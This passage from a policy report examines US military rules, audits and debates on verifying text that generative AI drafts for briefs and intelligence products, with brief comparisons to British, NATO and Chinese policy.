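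The Pentagon kept its first interim guidance on generative AI internal, but a spokesperson told DefenseScoop that it covered the role of users, senior leaders and commanders in dealing with the risks. A later memo set out "guidelines and guardrails". In December 2024 the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which leads the department's work on AI, published a toolkit for applying them (CDAO, *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo*, 2024). U.S. Marine Corps guidance refers to the same memo for its list of risks and covers text, images, audio and video. A toolkit can help an office manage the risks of a whole system, but an officer approving one draft needs a much shorter rule.

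The rule for press officers is firmer. *DoDI 5400.19*, the Department of Defense instruction on AI in public affairs, requires a person to verify that official information is appropriate to release. However, a statement can be appropriate to release even if there is little evidence for it.

Programmers have the strictest rules. An instruction in force since September 8, 2026 treats AI-written code as unverified input, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Reviewers must look for logical errors and subtle bugs, a person must approve changes that affect safety or security, and teams must record which models and versions they used. So someone has to review a model-written program that calculates bridge loads, while the Army memo only recommends checking a model-written statement that "tanks can cross". The difference is partly justified, because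 reviewers can test code by running it and can't do that with a sentence. But planners could just as well treat AI-written text in a brief as unverified input.

Some offices have set their own rules. Richard Creed, who directs the Army's doctrine writers, promised that people would review every line a model produces, according to DefenseScoop's *Army says it's using AI to help produce doctrine*. In one case a tool had drawn on an outdated manual while helping to write a test, and the Army acknowledged that the user caught the error only because they were an expert on the topic. A user who didn't know the current manual could have read every line and still missed the error.

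The table gives the standing of the main documents in December 2026.

| Document | Duty for someone drafting text with AI | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence directives 203 and 206 | Support judgments and cite sources, with or without AI | In force for intelligence products |
| ODNI's AI policy, 2025 | Answer for analysis derived from AI | In force for intelligence personnel |
| Army memo, June 2024 | Verify and label (recommended); answer for the product | Uncertain |
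| Army memo, August 2025 | Disclose AI records on request; system owners keep them | Uncertain |
| Pentagon AI strategy, January 2026 | None on checking output | In force |
| Presidential memorandum, June 2026 | None on checking output | In force |

It is unclear whether the two Army memos still apply as written, because Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the CDAO in January 2026 to bring all existing AI guidance into line with his new strategy. Neither memo obviously conflicts with the strategy, so both may be unchanged.

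Training in AI is becoming compulsory faster than checking its output. DefenseScoop reports that the Marine Corps now requires all troops to take a "Basic AI" course. The Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* says staff can use the three models on GenAI.mil to get a first, second and third opinion. This is a reasonable way to catch a mistake made by one model, but not a mistake that all three share.

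### The strategy and the presidential memorandum

In a strategy issued on January 9, Hegseth orders the military to become "AI-first" (Department of War, 2026). He wants the military to use companies' newest models within 30 days of public release, and he requires monthly reports on how fast projects field their tools. He also sets up a board that can waive any requirement not written into law. Hegseth lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers", so a rule on checking drafts would be safer from a waiver if it were written into a statute rather than a memo.

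Funding will depend mainly on how much people use each system and on its effect on the mission. Usage figures rise whether or not the drafts are sound. A measure of mission effect could include unsupported conclusions, but only if someone counted them. The 30-day target makes this harder, because the error rate a headquarters measured for one model may not hold for its replacement.

Hegseth also wants GenAI.mil to operate at all classification levels, and he wants a separate project to develop AI agents for work ranging from campaign planning to strikes. These plans would extend the use of language models from office memos to the documents commanders act on.

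President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026) makes commanders accountable for particular obligations, namely ensuring that AI use respects free speech, privacy and other civil liberties. A false claim about the cargo of a Chinese ship would not breach any of these obligations.

The memorandum also requires AI systems to be reliable, which it defines as performing as required, without failure, under given conditions. To apply this to report drafting, someone would first have to set a specific requirement, such as no more than one unsupported judgment in 200. Trump ordered a policy on governing AI in national security systems by September 3 and standard testing methods by October 3, and either could contain such a requirement.

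### Buying models that admit uncertainty

Other rules are meant to improve the model before anyone uses it. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, Vought (2025), the director of the White House budget office, told federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, ideological neutrality and "truth-seeking". The second requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and to "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory".

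The second principle comes close to what an intelligence staff needs. A model that followed it perfectly would report that nobody had looked at the north bank of the river. Agencies must get basic documents from vendors, including a description of the model and a way for users to report bad outputs. They can also ask what the developer did to keep answers factual, how the model responds when information conflicts, and whether the product can cite its sources. The memorandum, M-26-04, expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

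The memorandum exempts national security systems, although it encourages agencies to apply it to them where practicable. By law, these systems include those used for intelligence work, commanding forces and handling classified information. The exemption therefore covers most systems on which staff would write an intelligence report or a target file. Vought points agencies to other policies for such systems, including the Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI.

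The Pentagon turned the memorandum into contract language on October 20, 2026. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes three templates: one for choosing which documents to demand, one for telling bidders what to supply, and one for the contract itself. Compliance with the White House principles is mandatory, but each part of the department can tailor the wording to the risk of a purchase. If an output appears to break the principles, the department can send the vendor written notice, and the vendor has 15 business days to respond, according to MeriTalk. The terms are meant to be material, which gives the department grounds to act against a vendor that refuses to correct a problem.

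Fifteen business days is three weeks, too long for a notice to have helped in the Chinese ship case, where officials found the error with aircraft reportedly in the air. A contract officer would not have known about the report in any case, and no contract term provides a second reader for a particular draft. Notices are better suited to repeated faults. If analysts at several headquarters reported that a model kept changing "possibly" to "very likely", the Pentagon could use the contract to demand a correction that no single reviewer could make.

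This depends on people noticing and reporting the fault, and on someone at the Pentagon being able to judge the vendor's reply. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) found that some agencies had trouble getting technical experts to assess contractors' proposals. Hickok (2026) criticizes the White House memorandum for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts, which agencies need to amend only where practicable and, at the latest, before extending them. GenAI.mil opened two days before the memorandum, so the contract for its first model, Google's Gemini, would fall under this looser rule.

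### What the auditors found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the Pentagon's approach to "responsible AI" in *Actions and Opportunities to Implement Responsible Use in DOD* (2026). The department uses that term for its effort to make AI systems safe and trustworthy. The effort's six tenets come from a 2021 memo and cover matters such as oversight, testing and monitoring. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the memo is not a department instruction (KJZZ, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*).

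The auditors surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI project each. The answers below are from EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*.

| Subject | Answers |
|---|---|
| Project requirements that match the tenets | 4 of 10 had none |
| Continuous monitoring of outputs after fielding | 7 expected it, 3 did not know |
| Risks in operational use | 6 had identified some, 4 had not |
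| Bodies to oversee AI | 9 had set them up in guidance or begun to |

Some of these figures are less alarming than they look. An office that has identified risks may have looked harder than one that hasn't. A project can have demanding tests without matching its requirements to the tenets, and Czyz noted that some projects were at an early stage. The three "don't know" answers are more worrying, because monitoring outputs is how an office would discover that a fielded tool was making unsupported claims.

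The sample is too small for a department-wide estimate, and the auditors, who did not pick the ten projects at random, caution against generalizing. Even in a random sample, three such answers out of ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. The CDAO knew of 378 AI projects in February 2026 and thought the real number was probably higher.

The survey also provides little information about text-drafting tools. It ran from June to August 2025, months before GenAI.mil opened, and the projects it covered included automatic target recognition. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that Special Operations Command and the Defense Intelligence Agency each answered for a single system. None of the reported questions was about whether officers check a chatbot's claims against the sources.

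Two of the comments are more directly relevant to drafting. The Marine Corps reported that the department's responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, where staff write many of the most important documents. The Air Force reported that companies did not disclose enough about the data or workings of their proprietary models. The new contract language could help with disclosure, but not with the lack of tools on classified systems.

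The staffing findings apply to every kind of AI. The responsible AI division had filled three of its ten posts, and officials thought it was unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganization. By April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the 2022 plan were incomplete. The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, partly because officials were busy with guidance on generative AI. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* reports that another gap in meetings could keep the department from quickly resolving differences in how offices interpret its guidance. The Pentagon agreed to give the council a charter and address the staffing shortage, but had done neither by October 22, according to KJZZ.

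Three people could write a one-page checking rule, post it on GenAI.mil and sample some documents to see whether anyone followed it. Even ten people could not read all the drafts that more than 2 million weekly users produce.

### Britain, NATO and China

The UK Ministry of Defence issued its main policy on dependable AI, JSP 936, as a directive, which gives it more force than the American tenets have. The ministry has also had an AI ethics panel since 2021 to advise on and challenge its policies, according to its *Laying the Groundwork Responsible AI Senior Officers Report 2025* (2025). Like the Pentagon's plan, these measures mostly cover systems and the people who field them, so an officer could use an approved system and still overstate what a patrol saw.

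NATO's 2021 AI strategy commits members to keeping humans clearly responsible for AI and making its use traceable, including through review methods and sources. Traceability is the principle most relevant to a decision document, but the strategy leaves the procedures to members.

China's 2021 position paper on military AI, submitted to the United Nations, calls on countries to keep weapons under human control, hold people accountable and train operators. Because it is a diplomatic statement to all governments, mainly about weapons, it does not show what a Chinese staff officer must do before passing on a model's summary.

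### Speed or one standard

Hegseth argues for speed on the premise that military AI is a race. He accepts in the strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". CIA director John Ratcliffe argued similarly in ExecutiveBiz's *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (2026) that no approach is free of risk, so the agency should experiment and correct its course as it goes. If AI protects troops and reduces harm to civilians, as the White House memorandum claims it can, each month of delay also leads to avoidable deaths.

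A hypothetical example shows how strong this argument can be. Suppose a tool prevents two deaths a month and its errors cause one death every two months. Delaying its use for six months to develop a standard that removes all the errors would result in nine more deaths, and the standard would take 18 months to prevent that many. If the errors instead caused three deaths every two months, the delay would result in three more deaths, and the standard would prevent that many in two months. Nobody has measured how many deaths report-drafting tools prevent or cause.

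The second part of the case is that people doing a job find uses for AI that a central office would not think of. Hegseth wants to give operators AI tools, gather their feedback within days and update the tools quickly. In one modest example, the Army's doctrine writers use AI to search hundreds of texts for historical episodes that illustrate a point. One of them also kept a single "really powerful" sentence from three paragraphs that a model had written.

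Fast feedback works well for faults that users can see. A planner notices at once if a tool crashes or puts a port on the wrong coast, but may not notice an unsupported conclusion for months, if ever. Local experiments can therefore make a tool faster and more convenient while its users learn very little about how well the evidence supports its conclusions.

Supporters of a common standard worry that nobody is clearly in charge of the problem. According to Oliverio, Representative Don Bacon, a Republican, complained in 2025 that the Pentagon has plenty of senior officials but too little clarity about who is responsible for what. In their September letter, the three Democratic senators objected that agencies had put adoption and "experimentation" ahead of effective governance. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology sees no need to choose between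 adoption and governance, because he argues that responsible AI is the same thing as AI that works in operations.

Observers disagree about whether the White House's June memorandum puts speed ahead of safeguards. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes it as a shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first. The privacy group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), dismisses its commitments to civil liberties as lip service. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* says the memorandum requires both speed and safeguards. The text supports both readings because it calls for rigorous testing but leaves most of the details to later policies.

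A better argument for a common standard is that documents circulate beyond the office that wrote them. The ship report, for example, circulated across the military. If one office uses "verified" to mean that somebody opened the manifest and another uses it to mean that somebody read the draft, a commander who sees the word can't tell which check was done.

The two sides would disagree much less if they separated approving a tool from checking a document. Hegseth's complaints are mostly about approvals, which delay a tool before anyone can use it. A rule that someone must open the source behind a brief's main claim would not delay the adoption of a new model, and it would still apply after another model replaced that one.

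Checking would take staff time, so its scope matters. The Department of Energy requires users to check AI output for accuracy and context, in proportion to the risk and the intended use. If a headquarters drafted 200 documents a week with AI, fully checking them all at two and a half hours each would take 500 hours, or more than 12 people working full time. If a commander would act on only ten of them, checking just those would take 25 hours. The staff would still have to decide which ten to check, which is difficult because a routine summary can end up in a target file without its author knowing.
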